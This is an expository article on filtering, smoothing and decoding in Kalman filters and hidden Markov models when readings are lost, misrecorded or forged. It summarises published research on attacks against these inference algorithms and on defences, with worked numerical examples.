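# Robust filtering and smoothing when observations are corrupted: Kalman filters, hidden Markov models and autoregressive hidden Markov models

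## Filtering, smoothing and decoding in three kinds of sequence model

A dynamic Bayesian network is a probabilistic model of a sequence in which the same dependencies between variables repeat at every time step. Such models are useful when the quantity of interest, the hidden state, changes over time and we can observe it only indirectly, through a series of readings. For example, a radar returns noisy positions of an aircraft whose true position and speed are the hidden state, and a microphone picks up sound from which software must recover words. *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data* (Scutari, 2019) gives an example from ecology, where radio beacons record an animal's movements and its behaviour is the hidden state.

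Kalman filters and hidden Markov models are both dynamic Bayesian networks, but they are older than that term, which *Kalman filter demystified* (2018) credits to Dean and Kanazawa (1989). Kalman (1960) published the Kalman filter, which deals with continuous states, in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. Hidden Markov models, whose states are discrete, came out of a separate research community.

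*Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 2002) defines a network by a probability distribution for the variables at the first time step and a template for two adjacent steps. In the template, arrows run into each variable from its parents, the variables on which its probability directly depends. The parents lie in the same step or the one before. The product of all the conditional probabilities along the sequence is the joint distribution of its variables. The parameters stay the same from step to step, so a finite list of numbers describes a sequence of any length. The network is called dynamic because it models a changing system, although the graph's structure stays fixed.

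Here $x_t$ is the hidden state at time $t$, $y_t$ is the reading at time $t$, $y_{1:t}$ is the set of readings from time 1 to time $t$, and $T$ is the length of the sequence. Filtering computes $P(x_t \mid y_{1:t})$, the distribution of the current state given the readings so far. Smoothing computes $P(x_t \mid y_{1:T})$, the distribution of a past state given all the readings, including later ones. Decoding looks for the single most probable state sequence $x_{1:T}$ given all the readings.

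Decoding returns the most probable sequence of states, which can differ from the sequence formed by taking the most probable smoothed state at each time. Suppose that, after two readings, the sequence (1, 1) has probability 0.4, while (2, 1) and (2, 2) have probability 0.3 each. Smoothing gives state 2 a probability of 0.6 at time 1 and state 1 a probability of 0.7 at time 2. Taking the more probable state at each time gives (2, 1), which is less probable than the decoded sequence (1, 1).

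### Three models and their arrows

In a hidden Markov model the state $x_t$ takes one of $S$ values. The only arrows in the model's graph run from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ and from $x_t$ to the reading $y_t$. No arrow joins one reading to another, so the readings are independent of each other given the states. The parameters are the initial probabilities $\pi_i = P(x_1 = i)$, the transition probabilities $a_{ij} = P(x_t = j \mid x_{t-1} = i)$, and the emission probabilities $b_i(y) = P(y_t = y \mid x_t = i)$, which are densities when the readings are continuous.

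The linear Gaussian state-space model, the one behind the Kalman filter, has exactly the same arrows. Only the variables differ: the state is now a vector of real numbers, and both conditional distributions are Gaussian,

$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t + v_t.$$

The matrix $F$ moves the state forward one step, $H$ maps the state to what the sensor measures, $w_t$ is process noise with mean zero and covariance $Q$, and $v_t$ is measurement noise with mean zero and covariance $R$. The noise terms are independent of one another and across time.

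The autoregressive hidden Markov model does change the graph. It keeps the discrete chain, whose value usually goes by the name of regime, and adds an arrow from $y_{t-1}$ to $y_t$. For continuous readings the usual emission density is

$$b_i(y_t \mid y_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}(y_t;\; W_i y_{t-1} + \mu_i,\; \Sigma_i),$$

a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of the previous reading, with a matrix $W_i$, an offset $\mu_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma_i$ for each regime $i$. In other words, the regime selects which autoregression is driving the data. With $p$ lags, as in *Stochastic Gradient MCMC for State Space Models* (2018), arrows run into $y_t$ from each of the last $p$ readings. Every reading then appears in up to $p+1$ emission terms, its own and those of the $p$ readings that follow, whereas in a hidden Markov model it appears in one.

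Murphy calls the independence assumption of the ordinary hidden Markov model "quite strong" and notes that the extra arrow relaxes it with little extra computation. The resulting models fit the data with higher likelihood, though they do not necessarily classify better. Economists adopted them early. Hamilton used a model of this type for the US economy, whose behaviour he described as changing markedly between episodes. Exact inference remains easy because the hidden part is still only a discrete chain. It becomes very hard in models that combine a discrete regime with a continuous hidden state.

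### Recursions for a discrete state

A sequence of length $T$ has $S^T$ possible state paths, too many to list. The forward recursion avoids the list by carrying along one number per state, $\alpha_t(i) = P(x_t = i,\, y_{1:t})$:

$$\alpha_1(i) = \pi_i\, b_i(y_1), \qquad \alpha_t(i) = b_i(y_t) \sum_j \alpha_{t-1}(j)\, a_{ji}.$$

The sum applies the transition matrix to the probabilities from the previous step, and the factor $b_i(y_t)$ then weights each state by the likelihood of the new observation in that state. Each step takes about $S^2$ multiplications. Dividing $\alpha_t(i)$ by the sum of $\alpha_t$ over all states gives the filtering distribution.

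Smoothing needs a second pass, from the end of the sequence to the start. Let $\beta_t(i) = P(y_{t+1:T} \mid x_t = i)$ be the probability of all later readings given the state at time $t$. Then

$$\beta_T(i) = 1, \qquad \beta_t(i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, b_j(y_{t+1})\, \beta_{t+1}(j),$$

and the smoothing distribution is proportional to the product $\alpha_t(i)\,\beta_t(i)$.

Decoding uses the Viterbi recursion, which has the form of the forward recursion with a maximum in place of the sum:

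$$\delta_1(i) = \pi_i\, b_i(y_1), \qquad \delta_t(i) = b_i(y_t)\, \max_j\, \delta_{t-1}(j)\, a_{ji}.$$

Here $\delta_t(i)$ is the joint probability of the readings up to time $t$ and the most probable path that ends in state $i$ at that time. The algorithm also stores the $j$ that gave each maximum. At the end it picks the state with the largest $\delta_T(i)$ and follows the stored choices back to time 1. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, present all three algorithms in this form and design attacks on them.

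In a simple example, a valve is equally likely to be open or shut at the start. It keeps its position from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and a sensor reports that position correctly with probability 0.8. The sensor reports open, open, shut, open. Filtering gives the probability that the valve is open as 0.80 after the first reading, 0.92 after the second and 0.56 after the third. Smoothing with the fourth reading raises the probability for time 3 to 0.78. Decoding returns the path in which the valve is open throughout, which is about twenty times as probable as the path in which it is shut only at time 3.

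The autoregressive model uses the same formulas, with $b_i(y_t \mid y_{t-p}, \dots, y_{t-1})$ in place of $b_i(y_t)$. The past readings are known, so they affect the regime only through this term. *Hidden Markov Mixture Autoregressive Models* (2011) starts the forward recursion at time $p+1$, the first time with $p$ earlier readings, and sets the backward recursion to 1 at time $T$ as before.

### The Kalman filter

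When the state is continuous, the sum over $j$ in the forward recursion becomes an integral, which has no closed form in most models. If the model is linear and Gaussian, however, the filtering distribution is Gaussian at every step, so a mean and a covariance describe it completely. The Kalman filter is the forward recursion for those two quantities.

Let $m_{t-1}$ and $P_{t-1}$ be the mean and covariance of the state given the readings up to time $t-1$. The prediction step pushes them through the dynamics:

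$$m_t^- = F m_{t-1}, \qquad P_t^- = F P_{t-1} F^\top + Q.$$

The superscript minus marks quantities computed before the new reading arrives. The update step then compares the reading with its prediction:

$$e_t = y_t - H m_t^-, \qquad S_t = H P_t^- H^\top + R, \qquad K_t = P_t^- H^\top S_t^{-1},$$

$$m_t = m_t^- + K_t e_t, \qquad P_t = (I - K_t H) P_t^-.$$

The difference $e_t$ is the innovation, the part of the reading that the filter did not predict, and $S_t$ is the covariance the innovation should have if the model is right. The matrix $K_t$ is the gain, the weight that the innovation receives in the new estimate. The gain is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the reading. The matrices $P_t^-$, $S_t$, $K_t$ and $P_t$ do not depend on the readings, so an engineer can compute them all before the first measurement arrives, and the estimate $m_t$ is a linear function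 of the data.

The matching backward pass is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, which *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) derives from the same graph as the forward-backward algorithm. It starts from the last filtered estimate and revises the earlier ones in turn:

$$m_t^s = m_t + G_t\,(m_{t+1}^s - m_{t+1}^-), \qquad G_t = P_t F^\top (P_{t+1}^-)^{-1},$$

where $m_t^s$ is the smoothed mean and $G_t$ the smoother's own gain. Decoding requires no further algorithm here. The joint distribution of all the states given all the readings is Gaussian, a Gaussian peaks at its mean, and so the most probable path is simply the sequence of smoothed means. The sequence of filtered means is a different and generally worse path. *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory* (2014) makes this point on a simulated random walk, where each filtered estimate is the best available at its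 own time although the whole path they trace is not optimal.

### The random-walk example

In the simplest useful case, a scalar state takes random steps of variance 1 and a sensor reads it with noise of variance 1, so $F = H = Q = R = 1$. If the starting point is known exactly, the predicted variance before the first reading is 1 and the gain is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The next gains are 3/5, 8/13 and 21/34. These are ratios of Fibonacci numbers, and the fourth gain is within 0.0004 of the limit.

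To find the limit, drop the time index and require the variance to reproduce itself. One update followed by one prediction turns a predicted variance $P^-$ into $P^-/(P^-+1) + 1$. Setting this equal to $P^-$ gives

$$(P^-)^2 = P^- + 1, \qquad P^- = \frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 1.618.$$

The gain is then $K = 1.618/2.618 \approx 0.618$. The variance after the update, $(1-K)P^-$, is also about 0.618, and smoothing with a long run of later readings lowers it to $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, trace the link between this filter and the golden ratio to Benavoli and colleagues (2009). The predicted variance is 1.618, although their one-line summary can give the impression that this is the gain. A gain above 1 would move the estimate past the reading.

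In the steady state the filter forms each estimate as 0.382 times the previous one plus 0.618 times the new reading. Subtracting this from the true state shows what happens to mistakes. If $\varepsilon_t = x_t - m_t$ is the estimation error, then

$$\varepsilon_t = 0.382\,(\varepsilon_{t-1} + w_t) - 0.618\, v_t .$$

An old error is therefore multiplied by 0.382 at each step. An error of 10 in the estimate contributes 3.8 to the error one step later and about 0.08 after five steps.

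The speed depends on the ratio of the two variances. For a scalar random walk with step variance $q$ and reading variance $r$, *FILT3R* (2026), a method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from streaming video, uses the closed form

$$K = \frac{\sqrt{q^2 + 4qr} + q}{\sqrt{q^2+4qr} + q + 2r}.$$

The gain is 0.618 when $q = r = 1$. With $q = 0.02$, which the method uses for stable parts of the scene, it falls to 0.132, so an old error keeps about 87% of its size at each step and takes nearly five steps to halve.

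### Forgetting and observability

Old errors can decay in the general linear model as they do in the random walk. An error is multiplied by the matrix $(I - KH)F$ at every step, and it dies out when all the eigenvalues of that matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Standard theory guarantees a constant limiting gain with this property if the readings reveal every part of the state that does not fade by itself and process noise keeps disturbing every such part. The second condition fails if the state is a constant, with $q = 0$. The filter then becomes a running average whose gain falls like $1/t$, and an early mistake fades only at that rate. Old errors can also fade in discrete chains. If two filters process the same valve readings from different starting beliefs, each new reading adds the same amount to both filters' log-odds that the valve is open, so the gap between them stays the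 same. The transition step multiplies the gap by at most 0.8, so the two filters converge whatever the readings are. If the valve could never move, the gap would never close. The same argument covers the regime in an autoregressive model, since two filters given the same readings share the same emission terms.

A system is observable if a run of noise-free readings determines its state. For a state with $n$ components, this holds when the matrix formed by stacking $H, HF, \dots, HF^{n-1}$ has rank $n$. Suppose the state consists of an object's position and velocity. If a sensor reads position, the state is observable because two successive positions reveal the velocity. If it reads only velocity, the filter can track changes in position but cannot determine the starting point, so an error in the position estimate persists. Detectability, a weaker condition that is enough for the filter to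 settle, allows unobservable components provided that they decay on their own. For a hidden Markov model, the corresponding question is whether different states produce readings with different statistics. Two states with identical emission probabilities can be told apart only by their transitions.

### The assumption about readings

All of these recursions rest on a condition about how the readings come about. *Autoregressive Asymmetric Linear Gaussian Hidden Markov Models* (2020) writes it, for the ordinary hidden Markov model, in the form

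$$P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x_{1:t}) = P(y_t \mid x_t).$$

The linear Gaussian model satisfies the same equation, and in the autoregressive model the right-hand side also includes the last $p$ readings. The equation implies that the reading the algorithm receives is drawn from the emission distribution of the nominal model, the model the designer believes, at the true current state. It also implies that the noise in one reading is related to the noise in another only through the states and the lagged readings.

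No step of the algorithms tests whether this holds. The forward recursion multiplies by the emission probability $b_i(y_t)$ regardless of where $y_t$ came from. In the random-walk example, the innovations should have a standard deviation of about 1.6, yet the gain is 0.618 whether the innovation is 1 or 100. A received reading is corrupted if it differs in any way from the one the nominal model would have produced, whether a sensor dropped it, a clerk mistyped it or an attacker forged it. Robust methods replace the equation above with a weaker condition, and they differ mainly in how much corruption that condition allows.

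## How bad readings change what the models infer

A method that works against one kind of corruption can fail against another, so comparing methods requires knowing what determines when a reading is corrupted, what determines the false value, and how large the error can be.

### Kinds of corruption

Let $y_t^*$ be the reading the nominal model would have produced at time $t$, and $y_t$ the reading the algorithm receives. When a reading is lost, $y_t$ is blank. This is the mildest case, because the loss usually happens at a random time, no false value replaces the reading, and the gap is visible. It is harder to handle if the loss depends on the missing value, as when a thermometer cuts out above a certain temperature.

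In random misrecording, both the time and the value of an error are random, with rates the designer knows. For example, a clerk might write 7 instead of 1 in 2% of records. A misrecorded 7 looks like any other 7, but the designer can use the rates to work out how much to trust it.

Outliers from a contaminating distribution also arrive at random times, but the designer does not know how their values are distributed. In the usual formulation, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the noise in each reading comes from the nominal model's noise distribution $F$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from an arbitrary distribution $G$ with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

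Bounded perturbations can affect every reading, and an opponent may choose each one, but each must satisfy $|y_t - y_t^*| \le \delta$. Some methods limit the total squared size instead, requiring $\sum_t (y_t - y_t^*)^2 \le \delta^2$. This class includes both slow drift in a sensor's calibration and an attacker who makes only small changes.

Arbitrary replacement gives the opponent the most freedom over values. The opponent sees the whole sequence, chooses which readings to replace and sets them to the most harmful values. The only limit is on how many readings the opponent replaces, often stated as a fraction of $T$.

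No class of corruption contains all the others. In a long sequence, a method that tolerates arbitrary replacement of 10% of the readings will almost always tolerate contamination at a rate of 5%, because the number of corrupted readings is rarely twice what is expected. It may still fail when every reading is slightly off, and a method built for small errors everywhere may fail on a single large one. Limits on error size are meaningless when the readings are symbols with no natural order. Changing a 6 to a 1 is no larger an error than changing it to a 5, so the limit has to apply to the number of changed symbols or to their probabilities.

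### One wrong reading in the random-walk example

Suppose one reading of the random walk is wrong by 100 and all the others are correct. The steady-state filter adds 0.618 times the innovation to its prediction, so the error shifts its estimate by 61.8. Each later step multiplies the shift by 0.382, which leaves 23.6 after one step and 9.0 after two. In general, an error of $d$ in one reading shifts the estimate $s$ steps later by $K(1-K)^s d$. This shift is proportional to $d$, so it has no upper limit. A filter's breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted readings beyond which an opponent can make the error as large as desired. For the Kalman filter, it is zero.

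Smoothing spreads the damage in both directions, so it also harms estimates for times before the bad reading arrived. Decoding gives the same numbers as smoothing. In the middle of a long sequence the shifts are:

| Steps after the bad reading | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the filtered estimate | 0 | 0 | 61.8 | 23.6 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Shift in the smoothed estimate | 6.5 | 17.1 | 44.7 | 17.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

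Each row would add up to 100 if continued indefinitely. A lower gain makes the filter's error smaller at first but longer-lasting, and leaves the sum unchanged. With the gain of 0.132 that suits a step variance of 0.02, the first shift is only 13.2, but 6.5 of it remains after five steps.

The filter's variance stays at 0.618, a standard deviation of 0.79, even though its estimate is 61.8 away from where it should be. The next reading is correct but has an innovation of about −61.8. A rule that discards surprising readings would discard this good reading if it had accepted the bad one.

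The same filter does well against bounded perturbations. Its weights on past readings add up to 1, so if every reading is off by at most $\delta$, the estimate moves by at most $\delta$.

In a hidden Markov model the output is a set of probabilities, which cannot run off to infinity, so the natural measure of influence is the change in the odds between two states. Receiving symbol $k$ in place of symbol $l$ multiplies the filter's odds of state $i$ against state $j$ by

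$$\frac{b_i(k)/b_j(k)}{b_i(l)/b_j(l)}.$$

With finitely many symbols and no emission probability equal to zero, the factor by which one reading can multiply the odds between two states has a largest value, which the designer can find from the emission matrix. With Gaussian readings, the factor has no upper limit. If two states produce readings with means 0 and 1 and variance 1, a reading $y$ multiplies the odds of the second state by $e^{y-0.5}$, so a reading of 100 makes that state almost certain.

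The transition step limits how long such a mistake lasts. If each state persists with probability 0.9, as in the valve example, the predicted probability for the next step cannot exceed 0.9, however extreme the reading was. A single bad reading can still corrupt the decoded path. Compared with staying in the first state, a one-step visit to the second state and back multiplies the path's probability by $(0.1/0.9)^2 = 1/81$, so in the middle of a long run of zeros a single reading above about 4.9 is enough to insert a false visit. In an autoregressive model, a bad reading also enters the predictions of later readings, so it counts more than once.

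### What a guarantee can promise

Bounded influence addresses the random-walk problem directly. An estimator $m_t$ has this property if

$$\sup_{y}\,\bigl|m_t(y) - m_t(y_t^*)\bigr| < \infty,$$

where $y$ runs over every value that could replace the true reading. When the output is a distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, can take the place of the absolute difference. The bound need not be small, and it often concerns one reading at a time.

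A minimax guarantee concerns average error over a stated set of possibilities. The designer chooses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$ of probability models and looks for the estimator that solves

$$\min_{\hat{x}_t}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2\bigr].$$

A minimax estimator has the smallest worst-case error over a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible models. It is usually less accurate than an estimator designed for the nominal model when that model is right, and its guarantee does not hold if the true process lies outside $\mathcal{A}$. A similar problem arises when $\mathcal{A}$ contains possible disturbances instead of models.

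Other theorems compare an algorithm with an oracle, a hypothetical algorithm that is told which readings are corrupted and ignores them. They bound the algorithm's error by the oracle's error plus a term, or times a factor, that grows with the fraction of corrupted readings. Ordinary noise affects the oracle too, so the excess measures the error added by not knowing which readings are corrupted.

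Exact recovery is a stronger guarantee, under which the algorithm returns the true state whatever values the attacker wrote in. It requires redundant measurements. If three noise-free sensors measure the same quantity and the attacker has forged one of them, the two that agree give the true value. With only two sensors, nothing shows which one is forged. When the sensors also have ordinary noise, the corresponding guarantee is a bound on the error that depends on the noise but not on the forged values.

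A method can also return a range of posteriors instead of a single one, with a lower and an upper probability for each state across all the possibilities considered. In *Robust filtering and propagation of uncertainty in hidden Markov models*, Allan studies a related problem in continuous time, where the rate and observation matrices depend on unknown parameters that change over time. Allan quantifies how this uncertainty carries forward as observations arrive. The uncertainty is about the model rather than the readings, but a range of posteriors also suits a sequence in which some readings may be false.

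### Attacks on a hidden Markov model

Caballero and colleagues asked what an attacker gains by altering a complete sequence of readings before an analyst runs the standard algorithms on it. The attacker sees the true readings and may try to replace any of them. Each attempt succeeds with some probability and adds a penalty that represents the risk of discovery. The attacker maximises a weighted difference between the benefit of the analyst's wrong inference and the total penalty, which in the simplest version is the number of readings altered. The replacement values are arbitrary, and the penalty per reading takes the place of a fixed limit on how many can be altered.

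When the analyst filters or smooths, the attacker tries to change the inferred distribution of the state at one chosen time. A state-attraction attack aims to raise the probability of a particular state, while a state-repulsion attack aims to lower the probability of one, such as the attacker's own position. A distribution-disruption attack favours no state and maximises a measure of difference, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the distributions inferred from the true and the altered readings.

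When the analyst decodes, the attacker tries to steer the analyst towards or away from a whole sequence of states. The objective rewards large Viterbi probabilities $\delta_t(i)$ for the states the attacker wants. This is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, because the algorithm may still output a different path.

The attacker knows that the analyst uses a hidden Markov model, and knows its lists of states and symbols, but not its probabilities. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, calls this partial knowledge "grey box" and full knowledge "white box". Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, represent the attacker's beliefs about the initial probabilities and each row of the matrices. In the experiments these beliefs are correct on average. In the low-uncertainty condition, the beliefs have a precision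 of 10,000 and each attempt has a 95% chance of success. In the high-uncertainty condition, the precision is 100 and the chance is 75%.

The small example that shows the effects most clearly has three states, six symbols and five readings. Each row of the table gives one state's initial probability, its probabilities of moving to each state and its probabilities of emitting each symbol:

| State | Initial | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 | Symbol 4 | Symbol 5 | Symbol 6 |
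|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.699 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The true readings are 5, 4, 6, 4, 5. From these, the analyst gives state 2 a probability of about 0.95 at time 3 and state 1 a probability near 0. Caballero and colleagues found that, under low uncertainty, altering a single reading could raise the probability of state 1 to 0.8, and altering a single reading could lower the probability of state 2 to 0.1.

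In the emission matrix, symbol 6 is 200 times as likely in state 2 as in state 1, and symbol 1 is 699 times as likely in state 1 as in state 2. Replacing the third reading, a 6, with a 1 therefore multiplies the odds of state 1 against state 2 by about 140,000. The smoothed probabilities of states 1 and 2 become 0.82 and 0.04, or 0.78 and 0.08 on average if one replacement attempt in twenty fails. The two correct readings that follow both favour state 2, but they only lower the probability of state 1 from 0.93 to 0.82.

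The same swap changes the decoded path from state 2 throughout to 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. One false symbol changes the decoded states at times 1 and 2, where the readings were correct. If any one of the original five symbols might be false, the probability of state 1 at time 3 would range from about 0 to 0.82, and that of state 2 from 0.04 to 0.98.

Caballero and colleagues simulated every possible alteration of the five readings and concluded that effective attacks with few changes are "the exception, not the rule". Of the 25 ways to change one reading, 24 leave the probability of state 1 at time 3 at about 0.03 or less. Altering more readings improved the attacker's median result, but the results also varied more, and heavy alteration could still achieve little. Single changes were also less successful at disrupting the whole distribution or steering the decoded path.

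The pattern was similar in a randomly generated model with 20 states, 20 symbols and 20 readings. One altered reading lowered the probability of a targeted state by about 0.33 when attempts succeeded 95% of the time, and by about 0.26 when they succeeded 75% of the time. Cutting the precision of the attacker's beliefs from 10,000 to 100 barely changed those figures, but in distribution disruption it reduced the divergence caused by one altered reading from 2.06 to 1.36. Attacks on the decoded path had almost no effect, because at the chosen weights the penalty for each change exceeded the attacker's gain.

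A more realistic test used a part-of-speech tagger, a model whose hidden states are 29 grammatical categories and whose readings are words from a vocabulary of 300. The attacker altered a 30-word passage about talks on North Korea's nuclear program, aiming to have the fifth word, "six", tagged as a singular proper noun. Changing "six" to "u.s." raised the probability of that tag by 0.77. The printed passage differs from the original only in this word, but the table of results gives the share of words attacked as 13%, or about four of the 30.

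This success is less alarming than it looks. "U.s." is a proper noun, so the tagger labelled the altered sentence correctly, and the label is wrong only for the original sentence. The attacker did badly at some other goals, even when changes carried little penalty. When it tried to suppress a tag, it altered every word without changing the tag's probability. When it tried to steer the decoded path, it altered 74% of the words, and the resulting path differed from the target in 71% of positions, compared with 53% when it changed almost nothing.

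Caballero and colleagues tested their attacks only against the standard algorithms, with no defences added. They call for more robust inference algorithms and note that their attacks extend directly to Kalman filters and autoregressive hidden Markov models.

### Attacks on Gaussian inference

The states and readings of a linear Gaussian model have a joint multivariate Gaussian distribution. Filtering and smoothing are therefore cases of conditioning, or computing the distribution of some components given the values of others. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues study attacks on conditioning in general in *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (2024; journal version 2025).

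Let $m(y)$ be the conditional mean of the unknown components given readings $y$. Their conditional covariance $C$ does not depend on the values of the readings, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions from true readings $y^*$ and altered readings $y$ reduces to

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl(m(y)-m(y^*)\bigr)^\top C^{-1}\bigl(m(y)-m(y^*)\bigr).$$

The attacker wants this to be large and also wants the altered readings to look plausible. Plausibility is the logarithm of their probability density relative to that of the most probable readings,

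$$-\tfrac12\,(y-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_{yy}^{-1}(y-\mu_y),$$

where $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ are the mean and covariance of the readings under the model. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of the two, with each altered reading confined to a permitted range.

The permitted range matters because both terms grow with the square of the change. In the random-walk example, suppose that the latest reading equals its prediction and the attacker moves it by $d$. The divergence is then $0.309\,d^2$, and the log-density of the reading falls by $0.191\,d^2$. Once disruption has enough weight, a larger $d$ is always better for the attacker, so only the permitted range limits the attack. The perturbations are therefore bounded, and the Gaussian model determines the penalty for an unlikely reading.

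The state-space example tracks an object that moves at a roughly constant velocity in two dimensions. The hidden state contains its position and velocity, and a sensor reads the position at 11 times, from 0 to 10, with a noise variance of 0.04 in each direction. The readings run from (0.1, 0.2) to (19.9, 10.2). The attacker may alter each by at most 10% of its true value in one setting and 50% in the other. These limits are generous for late readings, since 10% of 19.9 is about 2, or ten standard deviations of the sensor noise. The first reading can hardly change.

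When the attacker knew the full model and put little weight on disruption, it stayed close to the true readings. At the 10% limit, equal weights produced a false path with about the right speed, while a weight of 0.9 on disruption kept roughly the true path but made the object appear slower. At the 50% limit the two patterns swapped. Proportional limits make it easy to fake a slower object, because shrinking every reading by a tenth mimics an object that moves a tenth more slowly from almost the same starting point. The model gives such a speed a high probability, since the initial eastward velocity has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5.

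An attacker who was unsure of the initial means and variances pushed the readings further north and less far east at every weight. The results are given only as plotted paths, without a number for the error in the estimated position, so the example shows the form of the attack better than its strength.

In another of the paper's examples, an analyst infers home values in four Arizona counties from those in eleven others, and the attacker may change each observed value by at most \$15,000. Two of the estimates moved by about twice that limit, from about \$45,000 to \$75,000 and from \$109,000 to \$77,000. The other two moved from about \$98,000 to \$88,000 and from \$41,000 to \$48,000. The divergence was 255, compared with 109 for random changes within the same limits. In a third example, an analyst predicts the interest rate of a loan from seven facts about the borrower. Altering each fact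 by up to 10% lowered the estimate from 12.7% to 12.1%.

An attacker with partial knowledge, whose beliefs were right on average, did about as well in the housing example, with a divergence of 257. Under two sets of wrong beliefs the divergence dropped to 58 and 38, less than random changes achieved, but under a third it rose to 310. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues suggest that keeping a model's parameters secret may itself be a defence. They leave the design of other defences to future work.

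### Work on defences

Published defences mostly protect tasks related to the one these attacks target. Castellini, Masillo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for HMM-based Anomaly Detection*, generate adversarial examples against anomaly detectors built on hidden Markov models and retrain the detectors on them. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how to learn the parameters of a linear system from poisoned data, using knowledge of the observation matrix to build a filter against the attack. The method learns a model of the system, so the state still has to be inferred separately.

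*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that has no fixed number of states and adds new ones as data arrive. An outlier can distort what the standard online version has learned about the current state's readings, and it can also trigger the creation of a state that does not exist. The robust version weights each reading by comparing it with its predicted value. The paper measures an outlier's influence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors from clean and contaminated data. It proves that the influence on the learned reading distributions stays bounded even when every reading in a batch is an outlier, provided that it was bounded before the batch.

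## Missing readings and recording errors with known rates

Adding a node to the network at each time step is enough to handle some kinds of corruption. The new node, $y_t^*$, is the reading the nominal model would have produced. It goes between the hidden state and the received reading, so that the arrows run $x_t \to y_t^* \to y_t$. The first arrow represents the usual emission probabilities, and the second represents the recording process, $P(y_t \mid y_t^*)$. If the designer knows that distribution, ordinary Bayesian inference sums over the unknown $y_t^*$, and the standard recursions still work.

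### Lost readings

If a reading is blank for reasons unrelated to the state or the missing value, the blank is equally probable in every state, so its factor in the forward recursion cancels. The algorithm applies the transition step and skips the weighting. In the valve example, a blank in place of the third reading gives a probability of 0.84 that the valve is open, compared with 0.56 after the report "shut". The backward and Viterbi recursions skip the same factor. An autoregressive model needs more care because the predictions of later readings also depend on the missing one.

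*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) derives the same rule for the Kalman filter by giving a lost reading a noise variance $\sigma^2$ and letting $\sigma^2$ go to infinity. The gain then goes to zero, so $m_t = m_t^-$ and $P_t = P_t^-$. The result is still the minimum-variance estimate, given the readings and the record of which ones arrived. In the random-walk example, one loss leaves the variance at 1.618 instead of 0.618. The next predicted variance is 2.618, and the gain for the next reading rises to 0.724. The equations don't include the arrival rate, so the designer need not know it.

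According to *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025), it is safe to ignore the reason for a gap only when, given any observed covariates, the pattern of gaps is independent of both the missing values and the hidden states. Clinical trials can break this condition. In an example from *State dependent missingness in hidden Markov models*, patients who react badly to a drug leave the study, which makes the drug look better than it is.

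The remedy is to treat the blank as one more symbol, with its own probability in each state. If the valve's sensor gives no reading 30% of the time when the valve is shut and 10% when it is open, the blank at time 3 is evidence that the valve is shut, and the probability that it is open becomes 0.66 instead of 0.84. In simulations in *Ignorable and non-ignorable missing data in hidden Markov models* (2021), modelling this dependence reduced bias when it existed and did not reduce accuracy when data were missing at random. It introduced bias when the gaps depended on time but the model allowed them to depend only on the state.

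Sometimes the gaps are invisible, because the surviving readings close up. If each reading vanishes independently with probability $\rho$, the chain may make several transitions between two received neighbours. The received sequence is still a hidden Markov model, with transition matrix

$$(1-\rho)\,A\,(I-\rho A)^{-1},$$

where $A$ is the original matrix. With $\rho = 0.2$, the chance that the valve keeps its position between neighbouring readings falls from 0.90 to 0.88. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) takes up the harder task of learning the parameters from such data, and reports near-ideal results when the omission probabilities are known, even if they differ from state to state.

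### How much loss an unstable system can bear

Skipping the update is optimal, but the error may still grow without limit. Consider a scalar state that follows $x_t = a x_{t-1} + w_t$ with $|a| > 1$, and let each reading arrive independently with probability $\lambda$. Sinopoli and colleagues proved that the expected error variance stays bounded if $\lambda$ exceeds a critical rate and grows without bound otherwise. In the scalar case the rate is

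$$\lambda_c = 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

A run of $k$ losses has probability $(1-\lambda)^k$ and multiplies the variance by about $a^{2k}$. The sum of these products over all $k$ is finite only if $a^2(1-\lambda) < 1$. For a growth factor of $a = 1.25$, the critical arrival rate is 0.36, so the sum stays finite as long as fewer than 64% of readings are lost. For the random walk, where $a = 1$, it is finite at any positive arrival rate. If half the readings arrive, the expected predicted variance is between 2 and 2.73 according to the bounds in the same paper, compared with 1.62 when no readings are missing.

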